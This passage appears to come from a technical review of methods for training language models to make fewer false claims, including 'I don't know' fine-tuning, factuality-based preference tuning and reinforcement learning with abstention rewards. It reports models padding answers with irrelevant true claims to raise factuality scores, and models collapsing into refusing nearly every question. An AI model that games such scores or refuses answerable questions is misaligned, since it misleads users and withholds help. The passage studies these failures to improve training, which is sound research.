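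Changing the order of the data may also help. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unknown facts and put a small number of known facts at the end. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. Putting known facts last also helped with types of fact that the final examples did not cover, which suggests that it did more than remind the model of particular facts.

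Dang and colleagues attribute the benefit to attention. They found that learning unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the name in the question, and that learning known facts restored it. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention changed very little during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the main pattern in a toy network with no attention layers. The freezing experiment fits Zucchet and colleagues' view better, because training only the feed-forward layers caused almost the entire loss. But it doesn't rule out a role for attention, which can shift when its inputs change even if its weights do not.

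### Training on "I don't know"

If a model imitates the answers attached to unfamiliar examples, a developer can choose what it imitates. Yang and colleagues, whose *Alignment for Honesty* supplied the prudence and over-conservativeness scores described earlier, did this with the chat versions of Llama 2 in four steps:

1. They took 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and had the model answer each one several times, for example ten.
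2. They calculated the model's expected accuracy on each question, which is the share of its answers that were correct.
3. They wrote a new example answer for each question. If expected accuracy reached a chosen threshold, they used one of the model's own correct answers. Otherwise they used a fixed apology for not being able to answer.
4. They fine-tuned the model on these examples.

Using the model's own correct answers avoids the problem of new facts, because the model learns to state only what it has already stated.

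The threshold determines how cautious the model becomes. Asked which main character of *The Lord of the Rings* is a dwarf, a model might answer Gimli three times out of ten and Thorin Oakenshield, who belongs to *The Hobbit*, the other seven. If the threshold is 30% or lower, the training example teaches the model to answer Gimli without reservation, and if it is higher, to decline. When a correct answer earns one point, an error loses *k* points and declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1), so a threshold of 30% suits a penalty of about 0.43 points. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of that chance, since a model that gets a question right 10% of the time has a 35% chance of getting it wrong ten times in a row.

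Yang and colleagues tried two variations that keep more of this information. In one, the example answer begins by stating a confidence level, such as about 90%. In the other, every sampled answer becomes a separate training example, and the apology replaces each wrong one. The question about the dwarf then appears three times with Gimli and seven times with an apology.

Yang and colleagues' honesty score combines prudence and over-conservativeness. A model that never declines scores 50%, because it has neither. A model that always declines also scores 50%, as does one that declines at random, on average. Only a score above 50% shows that the model declines the right questions. The score doesn't count questions that the model used to answer correctly and now gets wrong, so they track accuracy separately. They report that fine-tuning raised honesty markedly with little loss of helpfulness,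 whereas a prompt that allowed the model to decline was not enough.

Gekhman and colleagues ran an experiment that shows the price of this caution. They took their dataset of half known and half unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The results for 100 test questions, with training stopped at the best point, follow from the accuracy and response rates they report:

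| Example answer for unknown questions | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true fact | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

The second model gives about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer correct ones. If a correct answer earns one point, this raises the total score when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.2 points. Users still get 16% fewer correct answers, and the model declines or gets wrong some questions it could have answered. The new labels also removed most of the damage from long training. After 50 epochs, the model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, the same as at the best stopping point, although it answered slightly fewer.

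*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) kept the correct answer in each training example and added a statement about the model's certainty. If the model's own answer matched the correct one, the example ended with a statement that the model was sure, and otherwise with a statement that it was unsure. The ability to express uncertainty carried over to tasks outside the training data. Users of such a model see a doubtful answer with a warning, which is more useful than a refusal if they can check the answer. However, the examples still contain the correct answers to questions the model got wrong, so they can introduce new facts and cause the losses described above. A single answer is also a poor test of knowledge, because the label is close to random when the model is right about half the time.

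Ordinary instruction data is harder to handle because one response can mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. In a 2025 study of uncertainty-aware instruction tuning by Wu, Ni and colleagues, fine-tuning on such data made responses more helpful but less truthful, which they attribute to rare facts in the example responses. Their method trains the model to end its response with a note identifying the claims it is uncertain about. This preserved helpfulness and separated the more reliable claims from the less reliable ones. However, the doubtful claims remain in the text, so the benefit depends on whether the user reads the note.

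### Labels that go out of date

All of these methods label a question by what the model knew before training, but training changes what the model knows. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured this change in Qwen2-7B in *Gradual Learning*. They sorted about 169,000 questions into the categories of Gekhman and colleagues, fine-tuned the model on only the maybe-known ones, and then sorted all the questions again. Because sampling is random, they also repeated the sorting without training the model. The table shows the results after training, with the results without training in brackets.

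| Category at first | Later highly known | Later maybe known | Later weakly known or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 79% (91%) | 11% (9%) | 9% (0%) |
| Maybe known | 52% (9%) | 27% (78%) | 22% (14%) |
| Weakly known or unknown | 4% (0%) | 7% (5%) | 89% (95%) |

Suppose that before this training a developer had written "I don't know" for every question in the bottom row and labelled the questions in the other two rows as known. After training, the model could give a correct greedy answer at least some of the time to 11% of the "I don't know" questions, and it no longer gave any correct greedy answer to 16% of the known ones. Chance alone accounts for about 5% and 7%, respectively. The rates would differ in training that includes "I don't know" answers, but labels could still become outdated in both ways, teaching the model to withhold facts it can now recall or to assert facts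 it has lost.

Li, Fu and colleagues suggest that the model came to know facts outside its training data because those facts were connected to facts within it. Of the 5,121 names and other entities whose questions moved from weakly known to maybe known, 3,968 had a link to an entity in the training questions. This is only suggestive without the same figure for questions that did not move. The model may also have become better at recalling facts it had already stored.

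Sorting the questions again partway through training helps a little. Li, Fu and colleagues continued training on the facts that were maybe known after the first stage and mixed in some highly known ones to prevent forgetting. Test accuracy rose from 33.0% to 33.8%, and a further round brought no improvement. Repeated sorting also takes a lot of computation, because the method of Gekhman and colleagues needs 170 answers per question each time. Yang and colleagues note that the final Llama 2 chat model was the fifth version, and each round of training can make the labels obsolete. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem because it scores the model's current answers.

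## Training long answers to contain fewer false claims

A developer can label a short factual question as known or unknown to a model, but a biography doesn't fit either label, because the model may get 18 facts about a person right and two wrong. Training the model to imitate a corrected biography might also teach it new facts, with the side effects described in the previous section. Preference tuning avoids both problems. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a checker estimates which has the smallest share of errors, and training makes that answer more likely.

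Checking by hand is slow and expensive. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues therefore automated the whole procedure in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), and most later methods build on their design.

### From sampled answers to preference pairs

Tian and colleagues worked with biographies and with questions about common medical conditions. Their procedure has five steps:

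1. A small open model, Llama-1-7B, writes ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. For each of 150 medical conditions, it writes six answers to each of six questions.
2. GPT-3.5 splits every answer into separate claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. A checker scores each claim, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. In every pair of answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score counts as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people yield about 13,000.
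5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs.

Tian and colleagues compared two ways of scoring claims. One uses FActScore, which measures claim-level precision by having a small model check each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article. The other needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the language model answers it 20 times. If 15 of the 20 answers agree, the claim scores 0.75.

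The second method can give a false claim a high score, because it uses the size of the largest group of matching answers even if that group contradicts the claim. If a biography called Yo-Yo Ma a flutist and the model then answered "cello" all 20 times, the false claim would score 1. Such cases may be rare, since a model that answers "cello" so consistently will seldom write "flutist". A bigger weakness is that misconceptions also score high when the model repeats them consistently.

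DPO then minimises this loss:

loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*) ) − β log( π_θ(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*) ) ) ]

- *x* is the prompt, *y*_w the preferred answer and *y*_l the other one;
- π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer;
- π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before this training gives the same answer;
- β sets how strongly training holds the model to that copy, with higher values keeping it closer;
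- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
- E is the average over all pairs.

Each fraction measures how far training has moved the model towards or away from an answer. At the start both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other, the number inside σ rises from 0 to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

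The loss depends on which answer scored higher, but not on the size of the gap. A pair with scores of 95% and 40% has the same weight as one with 81% and 80%. The loss also treats each answer as a unit, so if the preferred biography contains two false claims, training tends to make those more likely along with the true ones.

Tian and colleagues compared their models with Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had tuned on human preferences. The table gives average numbers of claims per answer for models with 7 billion parameters.

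| Llama-2 version | Biographies: true / false | Precision | Medical: true / false | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, self-consistency scores | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

After training with Wikipedia scores, the share of false claims was 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. These were large gains for 2023. Human evaluators also found an improvement, rating the accuracy of Llama-1 biographies at 58% before DPO and 85% after it.

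The gain on biographies came with some loss of detail. The model tuned on Wikipedia scores gave 10% fewer true claims than Llama-2-Chat, and the one tuned on self-consistency gave 41% fewer. Much of that gap arises because both models began as the supervised version, which gave only 12.2 true claims. When Tian and colleagues applied DPO to Llama-2-Chat itself, the number of true claims rose slightly with either score, but precision reached only 83% and 81%. GPT-4 also judged most of the sampled answers less conversational than before, and some biographies no longer presented events in a natural order.

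### Why precision alone is a poor target

A reward for precision alone favours an answer with five true claims and no false ones (100%) over one with 18 true claims and two false ones (90%), although the second contains far more information. A model can therefore raise its score by leaving claims out.

Researchers have tried to correct this by also counting claims. One common measure, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, up to a maximum of 1. Another measure divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus 1, which slightly penalises very short answers. The table applies both measures to the two answers above and to a third that pads five relevant claims with 40 true claims about something else.

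| | 5 true | 18 true, 2 false | 5 true, 40 true but off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| F1@20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| True ÷ (total + 1) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Both corrections rank the detailed answer above the short one, but they rank the padded answer highest. A reward therefore has to measure relevance as well. Even with relevance included, scoring each claim separately will give a high score to an answer whose true claims are misleading in combination.

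### FLAME and FactAlign

FLAME (Lin and colleagues, 2024) was meant to protect helpfulness by treating factual requests separately. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), a classifier first decides whether an instruction asks for facts. If it does, the model itself writes the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, so that they don't introduce unfamiliar facts. Other instructions get human-written answers. In the DPO stage, answers to factual requests are ranked by factual precision, and the rest by a separate reward for following instructions.

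Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The win rates come from a language model that compared each version's answers with those of the standard pipeline.

| Training | Published precision, biographies | Rebuilt precision | Rebuilt win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 53.9% | 26.1% |
| Standard supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 42.3% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
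| FLAME, supervised stage only | 49.5% | 54.6% | 19.3% |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9% | 54.2% | 37.7% |

In both sets of results, standard preference tuning made biographies less accurate, and FLAME was more accurate than the standard pipeline. FLAME's published win rate was 51.2%, which suggested that the extra accuracy did not reduce helpfulness, but the rebuilt model reached only 37.7%. Amatya and colleagues had to replace reward models that were never released and a judge that was no longer available, so the drop may partly reflect those substitutions. The precision columns show that FLAME's advantage came from the supervised stage, since precision fell slightly in the later DPO stage.

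FactAlign, also published in 2024 by Huang and Chen, trains on individually labelled answers instead of pairs. It labels an answer as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, so an answer needs both precision and detail. Another term in the loss uses labels for individual sentences, to avoid rewarding false claims because they appear in a good answer.

FactAlign did better in the reproduction. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 190 prompts and found that it made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the Llama 3 model it was trained from. The smaller version they trained themselves, without the method's general-purpose data, got worse.

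### Scoring answers as the model writes them

The methods described so far use answers collected and scored in advance, which become less representative of the model's output as the model changes. Online reinforcement learning scores new answers at every step, so scoring has to be fast. VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results, took about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

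They had found that models trained to reason step by step made more false claims in long answers. Across six benchmarks, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They attribute this to training that concentrates on mathematics and code, and asked whether a model could learn to reason about facts instead. Their reward is

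*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

where *F* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and *R* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. For each question, the model writes four answers, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most precise answers, then tried DPO and several versions of the reward. A GPT-4o judge compared the trained models' answers with the original model's.

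| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Then RL: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Then RL: precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Then RL: precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Then RL: all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
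| Then RL: all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Detail fell by about a quarter in the supervised stage, which trained the model on the most precise of ten answers. The precision-only reward did not reduce detail further, perhaps because the added 1 in its denominator favours longer answers, but the answers became less useful. Adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures but worsened the win rate, because the model filled its answers with true but general statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave one sentence about him and then many correct facts about immigration law.

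The main model's reward uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to zero. Its precision is 23 points higher than the original model's, it makes 23% more supported claims, and the judge prefers its answers slightly more than half the time. Every measure is automatic, and VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores, although in different implementations, so the result may be weaker than it looks.

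Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, moved the searching to before training. For each question, the base model writes eight answers, and a verifier checks their claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims together train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true. During reinforcement learning, each answer then receives three factual scores:

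- recall, the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly;
- precision, the share of the checklist items it addresses that it gets right;
- truthfulness, the small model's average score for all claims in the answer.

If a checklist has ten items and an answer gets six right, contradicts two and omits two, its recall is 60% and its precision 75%. Padding can't raise either number, which is an advantage over counting all true claims. Padding could still raise the truthfulness average, although a length penalty and a general quality score discourage it.

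Li, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They report that rewards based on FActScore alone consistently raised precision but lowered recall, while their method achieved the best balance on four benchmarks. The checklist contains only facts that the base model already produced, so the method trains a model to include more of those facts in its answers and avoids the harm from unfamiliar facts. The method can't reward a true fact that is missing from all eight answers, except through the small model's prediction.

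Researchers can apply such rewards to the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a language model checks whether the available evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning, and the reward adds the resulting score to one for a correct final answer. This method is for questions that require combining several facts, not for long answers.

### FAITH

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train on short questions but aim at the same general goal of factual reliability. They begin by estimating what the model knows. It answers each question six times, and the results put the question in one of four "knowledge states":

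| | All six answers mean the same | The answers differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | Known, honest | Known, not honest |
| None is correct | Unknown, honest | Unknown, not honest |

"Honest" here means consistent. A model that answers "Sydney" all six times it is asked for the capital of Australia counts as honest but ignorant, which fits the definition of honesty as saying what one believes. But a model that varies its answers may be unsure, and calling that dishonest is misleading.

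The training prompt describes the model's knowledge state in words. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the correct answer even to questions whose answers it doesn't know, so this stage can teach it new facts. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus a value of +2, +1, −1 or −2 that depends on the knowledge state. Finally, a separate model looks up three Wikipedia passages and revises the answer.

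Puzzlingly, the second part of the reward formula, as Dong and colleagues write it, depends on the question's state and not on the answer. It therefore adds the same amount to every answer to a given question and doesn't train the model to favor one over another. The formula also has no term for declining to answer.

Dong and colleagues report the share of known questions that Llama-3-8B answers correctly, averaged over three datasets. The share was 61.5% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With FAITH, it was 72.3% after the supervised stage, 73.8% after reinforcement learning and 74.3% after the Wikipedia revision. Most of the improvement came before the new reward was used. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, reinforcement learning added 0.3 points across four datasets, compared with 1.2 in the original results. The model almost never declined to answer, although the method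 classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown.

When Amatya and colleagues asked their FAITH model for biographies, it showed an extreme case of the short-answer problem. The average length fell from 274 words to three after the supervised stage. The final model averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography but still had the highest precision of all the models they compared. The test is somewhat harsh, because Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers.

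### The methods on a common test

Published results are hard to compare because each method has its own starting model, data and checker. Amatya and colleagues applied FLAME, FactAlign, FAITH, Chen and colleagues' method and a fifth method, KnowRL, to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the resulting models on biographies, factual instructions and two sets of short questions. Apart from FAITH's three-word biographies, the only significant improvement over the original model came from Chen and colleagues' method, which raised F1@20 on biographies by 0.017 when irrelevant claims were excluded. That gain was no longer significant when the target was 23 claims instead of 20.

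The comparison shows that the benefits are not easy to obtain with limited training, which matters to developers who want to use these methods. It doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' 23-point gain, because Amatya and colleagues ran only 11% as many training steps, updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and trained each method only once.

It also revealed that Chen and colleagues' training, meant to reduce false claims in long answers, made the model much more likely to guess on short questions. The original model declined 81% of the questions in SimpleQA and answered 15% wrongly. After the training, it declined 41% and answered 53% wrongly, while correct answers rose only from 3% to 5%. Nearly all of this change came from the supervised stage, which teaches the model to reason before answering.

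The full reward could still favor a padded answer. At a weight of 0.1, the relevance bonus could raise the detailed answer's score in the earlier example from 0.86 to at most 0.96, below the padded answer's 0.98. Amatya and colleagues found real cases of padding in a first run without the bonus. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information and then described what garden designers do, which earned 0.93 for factuality. If it had written only that it had no information, it would have made no factual claims and earned 0.

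It is less clear whether training caused such padding. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with Chen and colleagues' full reward, and in at least as high a share of those from the other models that wrote at length. The reward allows padding, but this short run doesn't show that the model learned to pad its answers to earn more reward.

The checkers add considerable uncertainty. When Amatya and colleagues verified the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Two of them also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on such a checker will penalize some true claims, probably most often those about obscure subjects, where supporting evidence is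 hard to find.

### Letting the user choose

How much detail an answer should give up for accuracy depends on how it will be used. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to accept a required level of accuracy as part of the request.

The training data consisted of biographies from which low-confidence claims had been removed. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote each biography, GPT-4 split it into claims, and Mistral labeled each claim true or false, with the probability it assigned to "True" used as its confidence. The least confident claims were then deleted one by one until the share of correct claims, measured by FActScore, reached the required level, and GPT-4 joined the remaining claims into a paragraph. Repeating this for levels from 10% to 100% on 450 people produced 3,302 examples. Each prompt told the model to write a biography using information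 that it considered, for example, 90% certain.

The table shows how many biographies of 183 other people met the required level.

| Required share of correct claims | No level in prompt | Level in prompt, no training | Level in prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Prompting alone didn't help, but training did, most of all at the strictest setting. At that setting, 23.6% of the outputs contained only verified facts, and the rest contained at least one claim that the checker couldn't confirm. Requesting a level of accuracy therefore influences the model, but the result is far from guaranteed. A user who needs 80% accuracy would also do better to ask for 100%, since every fully correct biography meets the lower requirement.

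Gong and colleagues also report that training made answers more informative at the same level of accuracy. But their introduction defines informativeness as the number of verified claims relative to the length of the text, while their evaluation uses the total number of claims, true or false. The second measure counts an invented date as information, so it overstates what a reader gains from a longer answer, especially at the lower settings.

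## Reinforcement learning that pays for abstention

A user who demands that 90% of an answer's claims be correct is implicitly judging how much worse a false claim is than a missing one. Developers can build the same judgement into the reward. A correctness-only reward gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, whereas a three-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. In some experiments since 2025, this change cut wrong answers by more than half, but in others, models trained with much the same reward stopped answering altogether.

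### The answering threshold

Suppose a model has a probability *q* of answering a question correctly. On average, answering earns

*q* − λ(1 − *q*) = (1 + λ)*q* − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering earns more on average when *q* is above λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold as for the fine-tuning labels. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an unclear input.

If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, whether it should answer depends on λ. With λ = 1, the threshold for answering is 0.5, so the model should answer, which earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 on average. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 0.82, so the model should abstain, because answering would earn 0.6 − 4.5 × 0.4 = −1.2 on average.

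Developers can also keep the penalty at 1 and give abstention a nonzero reward *a*, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + *a*)/2. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining sets the threshold at 75%, the same as a penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining. A reward of −0.5 lowers it to 25%.

All this describes the best policy under the reward, but whether a model reaches it depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates.

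### Group-normalised advantages

Most of the experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards for that question don't change the model. A separate term, the KL penalty, helps keep the model's probabilities close to those of the original model.

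The table works out the advantages for three groups of four answers.

| Group | Advantages with λ = 1 | Advantages with λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 abstained | wrong −0.58, abstained +1.73 | the same |
| 1 correct, 3 abstained | correct +1.73, abstained −0.58 | the same |
| 1 correct, 1 abstained, 2 wrong | correct +1.51, abstained +0.30, wrong −0.90 | correct +1.19, abstained +0.79, wrong −0.99 |

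The size of the penalty does not affect the advantages in the first two rows, or in any other group with only two kinds of outcome, because normalisation keeps only the order of the outcomes and their counts. Raising λ from 1 to 4.5 therefore changes the advantages only in groups with at least one correct answer, one wrong answer and one abstention.

### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with the simplest three-way reward, λ = 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-way reward that treated all responses other than correct answers the same. The table gives averages over the four sets, in percent.

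| Correct / wrong / abstained | Before training | Correctness-only reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
| Llama, with documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |
| Qwen, no documents | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |
| Qwen, with documents | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by 61% to 79% from the starting point, while accuracy fell by up to four points or, for Llama with documents, rose by nearly seven. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than with correctness-only training, but the additional abstentions were still worthwhile by the reward's own standard. If the models had simply withheld answers that correctness-only training would have produced, only 12% to 22% of those answers would have been correct, far below the 50% threshold above which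 the reward favors answering.

TruthRL also generalized better to a different kind of task than supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama model that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on such labels declined to answer 91% of the questions. The TruthRL model declined 3% and got 85% right, slightly more than before training.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining and tested Llama on CRAG with documents:

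| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a reward of zero for abstention because it gave the highest score, but their score is correct answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions zero. If the score gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2. The experiment shows that the reward can control abstention, but the right setting depends on how harmful an error is.

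Wei and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version. They sampled 256 answers to every training question in advance, marked a question as unknown if all 256 were wrong, and gave +1 for abstaining on unknown questions. Adding this to the three-way reward lowered Llama's average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to labels that stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes. Supervised fine-tuning that teaches models to admit ignorance has the same weakness.

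### Models that never abstain and models that always do

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of settings on two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. It used multiple-choice questions from Indian-style medical entrance examinations, with "I don't know" as a fifth option and a penalty of 1 for wrong answers.

 Each result comes from about 100 test questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

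| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Qwen abstained steadily more often, while Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining. Granite's accuracy before training may explain the switch. It got 47% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, which is above the threshold in the first two rows but below it in the last two, where refusing every question earns more than answering every question. Qwen started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds.

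Answering some questions was still a better policy for Granite than refusing them all. When abstaining earned a reward of 0, Granite answered about 21 questions and got 15 right, so its chance of being right on some questions was probably above even the 65% threshold.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the same model failed in the opposite way and never abstained after training. Before training it had abstained on only 0.03% of them, so its sampled groups contained almost no abstentions for the reward to reinforce. Jha and colleagues tried to fix this with a round of supervised fine-tuning in which a random 30% of the example answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. A model trained without the extra round, and with a slightly different reward, got 66% right and 34% wrong, which is 31 points more correct answers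 and 8 points more wrong ones.

### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of mass refusal in the sampled groups. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, with the same reward as TruthRL. Early in training, most of the groups that provided a learning signal about abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstention always gets a positive advantage in such a group, as in the first row of the table of advantages, and there is no correct answer to reinforce. The model then abstains more and samples fewer correct answers, which produces more groups of this kind. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon refused everything.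 Larger batches made this "abstention trap" less severe, although accuracy still dropped early on.

KARL makes the reward depend on the group:

- if at least one answer in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1;
- if no answer is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1.

This alone doesn't avoid the trap, because abstention still gets the highest reward in groups without a correct answer. Gao and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, half the questions use a correctness-only reward, under which groups with only wrong answers and abstentions produce no update. The other half use the group-dependent reward so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward. The table shows the results on NaturalQuestions, in percent.

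| Correct / wrong / abstained | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39 / 55 / 6 | 23 / 45 / 33 |
| Correctness-only reward | 56 / 44 / 0 | 37 / 63 / 0 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 35 / 12 / 54 | 12 / 5 / 83 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 26 / 24 / 50 |

The mix of rewards in the first stage affects both abstention and accuracy. When Gao and colleagues used only the correctness reward there, Llama stopped abstaining and did not resume in the second stage, because there were no abstentions to reinforce. With only the group-dependent reward, Llama abstained on half the questions and its accuracy fell to 36%.

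Part of KARL's advantage comes from a lower threshold for answering. Suppose a model attempts a question in all eight samples, and each attempt is correct with probability *q*. An attempt earns 2*q* − 1 on average. An abstention in its place would earn +1 only if the other seven attempts all failed, so it would average 2(1 − *q*)⁷ − 1. Before normalisation, answering is therefore better once *q* passes about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward. A 20% threshold is too low for a developer who wants the model to answer only when it is probably right. For Qwen on NaturalQuestions, correct answers minus wrong ones come to 2 points for KARL and 7 for the fixed reward. But KARL leads on that measure in the other seven combinations of model and dataset that Gao and colleagues tested, so the lower threshold doesn't explain the whole improvement.

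*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed reward and corrects the advantages instead. It adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of every abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. In a group of three wrong answers and one abstention, *p̂* is 0 and the abstention's advantage rises from 1.73 to 2.73. If the three answers are correct, *p̂* is 1 and the advantage falls from −1.73 to −2.73. The correction comes after normalisation because changing the reward would shift the group's average and weaken the signal for rare correct answers. When Pan, Zhao and colleagues tried changing the reward, accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

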